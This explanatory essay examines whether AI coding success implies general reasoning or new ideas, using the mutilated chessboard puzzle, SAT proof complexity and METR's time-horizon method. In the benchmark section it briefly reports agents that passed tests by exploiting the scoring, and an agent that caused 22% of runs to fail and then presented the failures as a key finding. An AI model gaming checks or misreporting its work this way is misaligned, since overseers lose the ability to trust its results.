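# What AI success on software tasks shows about general reasoning and new ideas

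## The inference from working software to general reasoning

The best language models now write software that would take a skilled programmer days or weeks. Many people conclude that these models have general reasoning, the ability to solve kinds of problems they haven't practised, and some go on to expect new ideas from them. Whether that follows depends partly on why the software was hard to write. Some programming work is hard for people only because there is so much of it. A model that can handle that much work may or may not be able to solve problems that remain open because nobody has had the necessary idea.

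### How a language model learns to program

Training starts with text. Developers collect an enormous amount of it, including a great deal of public program code, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this forecast with the token that really follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the real token would have received a higher probability. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the procedure lowers the quantity

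$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to what people actually wrote. Good forecasts of code require a lot of information about code: an opened bracket has to close, and a function with the name "sort by date" will probably compare dates. *What role does LLM reasoning play for software tasks?* (2025), an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes the principle as pattern matching and statistical prediction. That is a fair account of the first stage of training.

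It fits the next stage, reinforcement learning, less well. Here developers train the model by reward, on tasks whose results a computer can mark right or wrong. For example, the model makes many attempts at a programming problem, and a computer runs each one against a set of tests. The training procedure then makes choices that led to a pass more likely and choices that led to a failure less likely. Nobody has to write a correct solution for the model to copy, so it can arrive at methods that weren't in any example it was given.

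Reinforcement learning needs results that are easy to check. Coding and mathematics provide them, which is why the method drove such large gains there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026); it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes long to confirm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around 2024, when developers released the first "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

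A model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that repeatedly carries out the model's requests, such as opening a file or running a program, and feeds back the results. This matters for debugging. Suppose a log shows that a new user's email address duplicates an existing one. A programmer might guess that the validation code is at fault, then read that code to check. The Thoughtworks article used this example in February 2025 to point out a weakness of the reasoning models of the time, which apparently could not look anything up while reasoning. An agent can form the guess, open the file, run the code and continue reasoning from the results.

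### How tests turn a program into a score

Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In software benchmarks, the score is usually the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes a set of tests. Each test runs the code on an input and compares the output with the expected one. One demanding example is MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, and the new version must reproduce the original's output exactly on both visible and hidden tests. The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to cryptography and bioinformatics software.

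Grading by test is objective and takes little effort, but tests sometimes fail working solutions and sometimes pass agents that haven't done the task. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark of software repair, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that failed working solutions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how reviewers check suspicious runs by hand for agents that passed by exploiting the scoring.

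Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic marking biases benchmarks towards clear-cut problems and away from the messy ones found in real work, even within computer science. Tests also check only output, so a pass shows that the code behaves correctly on the tested inputs, but not how its author came to write it.

### Software performance in late 2026

Results on such clear-cut work are very strong. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since surpassed, rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks, but says the model had probably seen the original code in training. The Decoder reported that the same model led MirrorCode at its release with 56%, and that every model failed the most complex programs. METR rates models by their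 time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it warned that its software tasks could no longer give reliable readings above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

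Results inside the companies are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Two months later, OpenAI said its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the same agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

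Epoch tried the leading models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best two met 65% of the standard for an employee, and that models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test with newer models in November and found that none of the six reached the full standard.

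### From the software to the reasoning

People have drawn large conclusions from figures like these. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how a single chart of software tasks has circulated among engineers and businesspeople, often with the message that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work. Researchers have also come to make broader claims about what benchmarks measure. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Its makers said in 2020 that it measured knowledge acquired in training. By 2024, the makers of a successor were describing MMLU and similar benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", which MMLU's makers had never claimed.

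Set out in full, the inference from software runs like this:

1. The system completes software tasks.
2. People need general reasoning to complete those tasks.
3. So the system has general reasoning.

This section accepts the opening premise, subject to the reservations about tests above. The premise that people program by reasoning is less secure, because experienced programmers do much of their work from habit. *What role does LLM reasoning play for software tasks?* also lists several tasks that a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, including writing a new function and turning a plain-language request into a database query. The premise is more plausible for longer work, since METR's typical multi-hour task is to repair a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault, and a person certainly has to think to do that.

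But the premise still describes what the work demands of a person, who has a human memory and reading speed and has seen a tiny fraction of the world's code. The conclusion is about an AI system, and it follows only if the system succeeds in the way people do.

A pocket calculator is a simple counterexample to this inference. To multiply 4,736 by 8,291 on paper, a person works out sixteen single-digit products, carries, and adds up four rows, which takes sustained attention. A calculator gives 39,266,176 at once. By the same form of argument, the calculator must have sustained attention, because it completes long multiplications and people need sustained attention to complete them. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the form of the argument is invalid, whichever ability it is used to infer.

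The calculator also fails for different reasons than a person does. To multiply an $n$-digit number by an $m$-digit number, a person must work out $n \times m$ single-digit products, so the labour and the risk of a slip grow steadily with the size of the numbers. A calculator with an eight-digit display works until the answer is too long to fit. It cannot show the ten-digit answer to 47,362 times 82,915, although a person needs only nine more single-digit products for it than for the earlier multiplication.

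Sühr and colleagues make the general point with a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The device may well return a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their remedy comes from psychology, where researchers who want to use a test on a new group first check for measurement invariance. Write $X$ for the test score, $\xi$ for the ability behind it, $g$ for the group and $F$ for the distribution of scores. The condition is

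$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y),$$

or in words: among test-takers of equal ability, the group makes no difference to the scores. A common model of a single test question is $X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$, in which $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the ability shows in the answer, $\alpha_i$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. In these terms the calculator has a high $\alpha_i$ and a $\lambda_i$ of zero. It scores well, and the score carries no information about attention. Anyone who reads general reasoning off a software benchmark assumes that $\lambda_i$ is about as large for language models as for programmers.

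Benchmark papers rarely include the data needed to check whether a test measures the same thing in models as in people. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found that 146 compared models with people and 305 did not. Even an average human score would show only whether people or models scored higher. Testing for measurement invariance requires the pattern of answers across questions.

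A good objection to the calculator comparison is that engineers built the calculator to carry out one procedure, whereas a language model handles debugging, data analysis and cryptography, including requests that nobody has phrased in quite the same way before. This objection adds a premise, that general reasoning is the only feasible way to complete such a range of tasks. The premise becomes more believable as the range widens, because a ready-made method for each task gets harder to imagine. It still isn't obvious, because a model that has absorbed much of the world's public code has a vast number of ready-made methods. Researchers have to find out by experiment how many benchmark tasks can be solved with something close to one of them.

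Agents appear to work differently from people in some ways. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps: they often write code in one go and have less to look up. This would be true of a system with a very large store of known solutions, but also of a very good programmer, so it is weak evidence for either explanation. A case from Epoch's trial is more informative. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, set their limit on text so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This is one incident, and researchers make similar mistakes, but it suggests that an agent can write competent code without a sound grasp of what the code is for.

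METR itself says on its page that a two-hour result does not mean an AI can do every intellectual task a person could do in two hours, because nearly all the test tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

### The opposite error

When a system solves a routine programming task with familiar patterns, its success is weak evidence that it can produce new ideas. It is also weak evidence that familiar patterns are all the system has, because a routine task doesn't require anything more. Nobody concludes that a mathematician who multiplies two numbers by the schoolbook method could never prove a new theorem.

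This matters in practice with the models of late 2026. Anthropic recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects in coding, finance and the sciences. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the same model solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one of them on a phase transition involving black holes. Someone who had watched it do only routine programming, and had attributed it all to recall, would have had no grounds for predicting the physics results.

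Weakness at software is also a poor guide to general reasoning. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared models on Epoch's scale, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The three-point gap is modest, but ranking the two models by their software scores would have given the wrong leader in mathematics.

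## Two kinds of difficulty: long work and missing ideas

A programming project and an open problem in mathematics can both take a skilled person months. The programmer may know roughly what has to be done in the first week and spend the rest of the time doing it. The mathematician may try every technique in the literature without success, then finish within days of finding the right idea. The number of hours doesn't distinguish these cases, so the two kinds of difficulty need separate definitions.

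### Definitions

A laborious task takes a competent person a long time even though each step is of a known kind. Moving a large program from one database to another is usually like this. There may be four hundred queries to rewrite, but any experienced programmer knows how to rewrite a query. A task needs a new idea if known methods, carried out correctly, cannot solve it with a feasible amount of time and resources.

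To put this more exactly, let $M$ be the set of methods known at the time, including the routine ways of combining them. Let $c(m, T)$ be the cost of solving task $T$ by method $m$ without mistakes, which is infinite if the method never gets there, and let $B$ be the most that anyone could spend. The task needs a new idea when

$$\min_{m \in M} c(m, T) > B.$$

A task is laborious when the method requiring the least effort takes less than $B$ but would still take a competent person a long time. For the same $M$ and $B$, no task has both kinds of difficulty, and most everyday tasks have neither.

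The word "correctly" is there because people often get long calculations wrong through a slip, which doesn't show that the calculation needed an idea. The words "at feasible cost" are there because trying every possibility is a known method that works in principle for many problems. For example, it would break a cipher with a 128-bit key, but at a billion billion keys per second this would take about ten trillion years. Breaking the cipher in an afternoon, without stealing the key, would require an idea.

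A task with a clever shortcut may still be solvable without a new idea. Batchelder and Alexander (2012), in *Insight Problem Solving*, discuss a puzzle in which two trains start 100 miles apart and travel toward each other, each at 50 miles per hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 100 miles per hour until they collide. The fly's first leg is 66⅔ miles long and each later leg is a third of the one before, so a patient person can add up the series to get the total distance, 100 miles. It is quicker to notice that the trains meet after one hour, in which the fly covers 100 miles.

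Tasks can also be hard for reasons other than long work or a missing idea. A programmer who has to read files in an undocumented format may be stuck until they can reach the retired engineer who designed it. A request to make a website "feel more modern" is hard to satisfy because nobody has said what would count as success. Carrying servers up a flight of stairs is hard because they are heavy. An AI system that fails at tasks like these may have lacked only a fact, a clear goal or a body.

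### The mutilated chessboard

One old puzzle can be approached either through long work or with an idea, which makes the two unusually easy to compare. Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares from a chessboard leaves 62 squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover them all.

The laborious way is to search. You place a domino on the first empty square, then on the next, and continue until some square can't be covered. Then you take back the last domino that could have gone elsewhere and try the alternative. No step requires any thought, but because no covering exists, you have to try every branch before you know the answer.

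The quick way uses the colours of the squares. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no covering exists. The argument works for a board of any even width, without getting longer as the board grows, because removing the corners always leaves two more squares of one colour than the other.

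John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, used the puzzle for decades to test programs that prove theorems. *Creative Solutions to Problems* (McCarthy, 1999) calls a solution creative if it involves concepts absent from the statement of the problem and the general knowledge surrounding it. The colours are visible on any chessboard, but most people take them for decoration, and the question about dominoes doesn't mention them. McCarthy also warned against equating creativity with difficulty, though the two usually go together.

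This definition concerns the solution, whereas needing a new idea is a property of the task. The shortcut in the train puzzle, for example, brings in a new way of looking at the problem, but the puzzle can be solved without it. Different ideas may also solve the same task. McCarthy's lectures on the chessboard led to an informal contest to find the least creative proof, and Shmuel Winograd of IBM entered one that ignores colour. The top row has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must hang down into the next row. That leaves an odd number of its eight squares to cover, so an odd number hang down again, and the pattern continues down the board. An odd number of dominoes therefore cross each of the seven boundaries between rows, which makes the total number of vertical dominoes odd. The same reasoning sideways gives an odd number of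 horizontal ones. The total must then be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes. McCarthy judged that this proof was creative after all, and guessed that it contained one creative idea, with the rest straightforward for a good mathematician.

If that guess is right, we may be able to recognise a task that needs an idea by how much a short hint helps. Marvin Minsky's entry in the contest counts the dominoes that must cross from each diagonal of the board to the next, starting beside a missing corner. McCarthy gave this instruction to a veterinarian, who needed nothing more to finish the proof, though McCarthy noted that this was a sample of one. A one-sentence hint for the four hundred database queries would leave nearly all the work to do.

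### How search grows with the board

Computers search for coverings much faster than people do. The usual tool is a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold together. Each possible domino position becomes a variable, true if a domino lies there. For every square, one condition requires a domino to cover it, and others forbid two dominoes from covering it at once. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, by Heule, Kiesl and Biere, reports 760 variables and 2,552 conditions for a 20 × 20 board.

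Many solvers are based on a rule of inference called resolution. From "A or x" and "B or not x", it derives "A or B", since x can't be both true and false. The solver proves that no covering exists by deriving a contradiction. This is quick on the ordinary 8 × 8 board. McCarthy reported that Mark Stickel's program took 80.3 seconds at first and later 5.3 seconds on a 1990s desktop processor. A computer can therefore solve the original puzzle by work alone, and McCarthy called such proofs "genuinely non-creative".

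Larger boards are another matter. McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, had conjectured that the puzzle would be very difficult for proof programs, and Dantchev and Riis (2001), in *Planar tautologies hard for resolution*, settled the conjecture for resolution. They proved that on a board of $2n \times 2n$ squares, every resolution proof has length at least

$$2^{\Omega(n)},$$

which means at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$ once $n$ is large enough. Each time the board's width grows by a certain fixed amount, this minimum doubles. The bound is also tight, as Dantchev, in *On Resolution Complexity of Matching Principles*, reports, so it gives the true rate of growth and not just a cautious estimate. It covers even the shortest resolution proof, so a solver can't escape it by choosing its steps more cleverly.

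The growth shows up early in practice. Six boards, from 15 × 15 to 20 × 20, were among the problems in the 2018 SAT Competition, and no solver managed either of the two largest within 5,000 seconds. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, found that Kissat, a SAT solver, produces a proof of more than 65 million clauses for the 20 × 20 board. (A clause is a single "or" condition of the kind that resolution combines.)

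So a solver restricted to resolution can handle the small board through long work but needs another method for a large one, although the puzzles differ only in size. Whether a task needs a new idea always depends on which methods count as known, and the theorem is only about resolution. Standard algorithms for matching pairs quickly decide whether dominoes can cover a given region, even a huge one, so someone who knows them and sees that they apply doesn't need a new idea for any board.

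Logic has a formal counterpart to the missing idea. In extended resolution, a proof may introduce a new variable that stands for any combination of old ones, much as a mathematician introduces a new concept. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) explains that building such definitions on top of one another can shorten proofs exponentially. According to the paper, no known program used the method, because virtually nothing was known about how to choose new variables that would help.

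Bryant and colleagues chose the definitions themselves. Their new variables form counters that move across the board column by column and track the surplus of one colour over the other. The counters record only the remainder after division by 3, which keeps them small and is enough to show the mismatch. They keep proofs under a million clauses for boards up to about 140 × 140. Reusable lemmas, which let the proof establish a repeated pattern once and apply it many times, extend this to boards up to 384 × 384.

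### The arithmetic of steps and ideas

Long work and missing ideas also respond to different improvements, as a little probability shows. Suppose a task consists of $n$ known steps, a system gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the result. The system then succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{all steps right}) = p^n.$$

If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a system completes 100 steps with probability 0.37 when $p = 0.99$ and 0.90 when $p = 0.999$. It has an even chance of completing about $0.69/(1-p)$ steps, which is 69 in the first case and 693 in the second. A system that makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore do work ten times as long, even if it can't do any new kind of step.

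Checking has the same effect. If the system notices and repairs a share $d$ of its mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-d)$. With $p = 0.99$ and $d = 0.9$, that chance falls from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, and the chance of success on 100 steps again rises from 0.37 to 0.90. This helps explain why agents can complete much longer programming tasks than a model that must write everything in one go. But real mistakes aren't independent. An agent that misreads the specification at the start may carry out every later step perfectly and still fail.

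For an idea, the number of attempts matters more. If each independent attempt produces the necessary idea with probability $q$, the idea appears at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$P(\text{idea appears}) = 1 - (1-q)^k.$$

With $q = 0.001$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the chance of at least one success is 0.63. With $q$ at one in a million, a thousand attempts give a chance of only about one in a thousand, and an even chance takes nearly 700,000. Enough attempts can make an unlikely success probable, which is the argument for setting a large team of agents on an open problem. The argument is weaker if the agents all think alike, because a thousand attempts that start from the same wrong assumption are little more likely to succeed than one.

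The formula gives the chance that the idea appears somewhere in the pile, but somebody still has to find it there. Suppose $q = 0.001$, and a reviewer accepts every correct idea but also one wrong idea in a hundred. The share of accepted ideas that are correct is then

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09,$$

or about one in eleven. If the reviewer accepts only one wrong idea in ten thousand, the share rises to about 0.91. Problems with an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a set of tests, therefore suit this approach far better than problems where experts must weigh each suggestion.

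One example is Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which came up in an online discussion that Abram Demski opened in 2025 by asking for original insights from language models. FunSearch used a language model to write millions of programs, a few of which constructed a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. Finding large sets of this kind is a known problem in combinatorics. A success rate of a few in millions would be useless if a person had to study each program, but a computer can run the program and count the points. The system also built later programs on the better earlier ones, so the attempts weren't independent and $q$ rose as the search went on.

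If $q$, the success rate per attempt, is zero, more attempts don't help. A solver that uses plain resolution on the domino variables can never produce a statement about a newly defined counter, because its rule never introduces a new variable. In most real cases nobody knows whether $q$ is zero or only small. A run of $k$ failures is compatible with any $q$ up to about $3/k$, since at that value a system would fail every time with probability 0.05. After a thousand failures, the success rate could therefore still be as high as three in a thousand, and a few thousand more attempts might well produce a success.

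### What the solver already knows

Psychologists call problems that require a missing idea "insight problems" and have studied them for about a century. Batchelder and Alexander contrast these with the "move problems" that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon analysed. A move problem has a starting state, a description of the goal, and operators that lead from one state to another, like the legal moves in a game. In an insight problem, the solver's first representation of the problem doesn't allow a solution. Once the solver finds a better representation, the answer follows quickly, usually from knowledge the solver already had.

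The chessboard fits this description well, yet Batchelder and Alexander class it as a move problem, presumably because it can be described entirely in terms of states (partly covered boards) and moves (adding a domino). But as the large boards show, a problem can have clear moves and still be infeasible to solve by making moves alone. So the psychologists' categories don't exactly match the distinction between laborious tasks and tasks that need a new idea.

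Whether someone finds the better representation depends a great deal on experience. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports an experiment in which chess players solved the mutilated chessboard problem more often than people who didn't play chess, presumably because the colours of squares are part of how chess players think about a board. They had no such advantage on the eight-coin problem, another insight problem, where knowing chess doesn't help. If the same puzzle needs an idea from one person and little more than recall from another, it seems wrong to say that the puzzle itself needs an idea, and this seems to be a problem for the whole distinction between long work and missing ideas.

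The definition allows for this because it includes the set of known methods, $M$. $M$ has to contain everything on record if the claim is that a solution is new to the world, but for a claim about one person or AI system, it should contain what that solver has already encountered. The mutilated chessboard is therefore useless today as a test of whether a language model can have ideas. The colouring argument has been in print for decades and is widely available online, so a model that gives it was very probably trained on it.

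Knowledge can also hinder problem solving. *Inflexibility of experts* describes experiments in which chess players faced positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, and their performance dropped to about the level of players three standard deviations below them in skill. In theory, adding methods to $M$ never increases the work a task requires, but a real solver may choose the wrong method and stop looking. A system's failure on a problem for which it knows the right method is therefore weak evidence that the problem needed a new idea.

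### Ideas in hindsight

Ideas tend to look obvious once someone has explained them. Batchelder and Alexander list this as a mark of insight problems. People who failed to solve one understand the solution as soon as they see it, and are often surprised by how simple it is. Batchelder had watched more than 2,000 students struggle with such puzzles. Readers who have seen the colouring argument find it hard to believe that anyone would spend an hour filling boards with dominoes, and can easily conclude that the puzzle never needed much of an idea. The same bias can affect judgements of AI. A critic who reads a short machine-made proof may call it routine, even though people had tried to find one for thirty years and failed.

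The remedy is to classify a task before its solution is known, or from evidence that the solution doesn't affect. The bound that Dantchev and Riis proved is the best kind of evidence, because thinking of colours doesn't shorten any resolution proof. Few tasks have such a theorem, so the evidence is usually a record of competent people who applied the known methods and failed. Its strength depends on how many people tried and how hard. If only a few people have looked at a problem, it may be unsolved just because it was neglected.

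The feeling of insight doesn't help much in telling the two kinds of difficulty apart. The chess players who solved the mutilated chessboard more often than the others also reported a weaker "Aha!" for the same solution. *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* found that people feel insight more often with correct solutions than with wrong ones, but the link is weaker for matchstick puzzles. The feeling seems to depend on how a particular person reached the solution, and it can't be used to classify a machine's solution.

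### Insight as search

Human insight may itself be a kind of search. If so, the difference between long work and missing ideas might only be whether people can watch the search. Simon and Newell's *Human Problem Solving* compares a psychologist to someone watching a magician pull a rabbit from a hat, who can enjoy the mystery or ask what processes produced the rabbit. Simon and Newell preferred to ask, and their theory describes thinking as a search through possible states of a problem.

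One participant in the discussion that Demski opened compared their own work, creating new mathematics, to brute-force or evolutionary search. A mathematician comes up with five half-baked generalisations, rejects four, and finds that the fifth doesn't work either, but notices an interesting object along the way. On this view, new ideas come from making many low-effort attempts and being good at recognising the promising ones.

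Search has led to a new idea about the chessboard problem itself. Heule and colleagues ran a modified solver that could use a stronger rule than resolution, and strikingly short steps in its proofs led them to a new argument. Two horizontal dominoes stacked one above the other cover a 2 × 2 block, and so do two vertical dominoes side by side. Any full covering that contains the stacked pair can be changed into one that doesn't, so a solver can forbid stacked pairs without losing a solution. Forbidding these and one similar pattern makes the remaining search easy, and the work grows only as $n^3$. Producing a proof for a 50 × 50 board took a second. The program had no information about colour and wasn't set up to look for such an argument, but people had to work out what its short steps meant in general.

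It seems likely, then, that search plays a large part in having ideas. The distinction allows for this, because it compares a task with the methods available for it and leaves open how people find new ones. Where the search takes place matters more. *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* gives the example of putting 27 animals into four pens so that each pen holds an odd number. Four odd numbers always add up to an even number, so searching every way of dividing the animals among separate pens will fail. The solution is to put one or more pens inside a larger one. Someone might find that by searching too, but only if they search through different arrangements of the pens, which most people don't think to vary.

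Experiments suggest that people need both kinds of search. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* models insight as an interplay between search and changes of representation. In tests with 168 participants, neither a hint about where to search nor a hint about the representation had much effect on its own. This also limits the hint test described above, because a hint that fails to help may have supplied only part of what was missing.

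Using the definition to judge AI raises one more problem. If a system regularly finds ideas by search, then running that system is itself a known method, and everything it can solve with reasonable resources becomes merely laborious. No achievement could then count as evidence that the system has ideas. Fixing $M$ as the methods that were available without the system under test avoids this problem. People already apply this rule to each other when they accept that a theorem needed a new idea, even though one could have asked the mathematician who proved it.

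### Examples from software

Software contains all of these cases, and it can be hard to tell from a short request which one applies. Willison (2024), in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, recalls a comic strip in which a customer wants an app to check whether a user's photo was taken in a national park. The programmer asks for a few hours, since this only means looking up the location on a map. When the customer also wants the app to check whether the photo shows a bird, the programmer asks for a research team and five years. Willison points out that ten years later, the same request had become trivially easy because ready-made image models were available.

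Rebuilding the bioinformatics toolkit from Epoch AI's test is mostly long work, because the required behaviour was fixed in advance and known methods had already produced it in a working program. Migrating a company's code to a new version of a programming language is similar, except for the occasional component that no standard fix can repair.

Many projects need an idea and a lot of work besides. If the idea has to appear within $k$ attempts and $n$ known steps then have to go right, the chance of success is roughly

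$$\left[1-(1-q)^k\right] p^n.$$

With $q = 0.001$, $k = 1{,}000$, $n = 100$ and $p = 0.99$, the chance is 0.23. Raising $p$ to 0.999 increases it to 0.57. But if $q$ is one in a million, the chance stays below one in a thousand even for a system that never makes a mistake. Training may improve both $p$ and $q$, but evidence that a system can finish longer routine work is direct evidence only about $p$.

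Another experiment by Bryant and colleagues shows both kinds of difficulty in one piece of software. A standard solver had to prove that ten colours aren't enough for the squares of a 10 × 10 board if no two squares a queen's move apart may share a colour. It failed to finish within an hour. The missing idea is that the ten squares in each row must all have different colours, so all ten colours must appear in every row, and the same is true of every column and both long diagonals. This is obvious to a person who thinks of it, but solvers can't easily infer it. When the researchers added these facts, the solver finished in 12.5 seconds.

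The idea can be stated in one sentence, but carrying it out took substantial engineering. The researchers had to prove the added facts in a form that a computer could check, and deriving each fact separately would have taken 427,240 clauses. They reduced this to 9,773 by writing a single lemma and applying it to the 22 rows, columns and long diagonals. The complete proof, including the solver's remaining search, still has 403,613 clauses.

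## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon, the most widely quoted measure of AI progress, rates the difficulty of tasks by how long they take skilled people. A task that is long but routine can therefore get the same rating as one that needs an idea. The meaning of a 27-hour horizon depends on how METR calculates it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in three sets. The shortest 66 are single steps that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people from one minute to about 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format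 to another and write a script that does the conversion. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are open-ended machine learning engineering problems, with eight hours allowed for each.

METR first timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents and were paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing quickly. The length of a task is the geometric mean time of only the successful attempts. If two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of one times four). Of roughly 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks, 286 were successful and usable, and METR estimated the times for 21 tasks without a usable success. The RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score that people reached in about that time.

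Next, each AI model attempts every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers then fit a curve to the model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted parameters. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from ten to twenty.

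The table shows a small example. All of its numbers are invented.

| Human time | Successes | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 of 10 | 0.91 |
| 1 hour | 7 of 10 | 0.68 |
| 4 hours | 3 of 10 | 0.32 |
| 16 hours | 1 of 10 | 0.09 |

The best fit has $h$ = 2 hours and $\beta$ of about 1.09. The curve crosses 50% at two hours, though none of the tasks takes two hours, and 80% at about 34 minutes. These times would be the system's 50% and 80% horizons. Real models show a similar gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes.

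Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

### From one hour to 27

Growth has since become much faster. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had already estimated tenfold annual growth. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

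The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. In January 2026, METR published a note on the method's limits by one of the paper's main authors. It gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an even wider interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test set has few very long tasks and that the human times for these are more often guesses.

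To keep up with improving models, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That was no longer enough by June, when METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. Timing people on long tasks also takes a lot of labor. Two people working on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would need 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original paper combined.

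*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to test how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is expected, because if every task really took people twice as long, every model's horizon would double and the slope of the trend line would stay the same. An error that grows with task length could still bend the line, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks.

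### Scholl's criticism

More precise timing would not help if time is the wrong thing to measure. Scholl (2025), in *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage. If time measured difficulty, Amundsen's achievement would be three-fifths as hard as Shannon's, and it is not clear what that would mean. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel would take an enormous amount of physical energy, whereas discovering the laws of electromagnetism was hard for scientific reasons. Scholl doubts that hours are a common unit for both kinds of difficulty.

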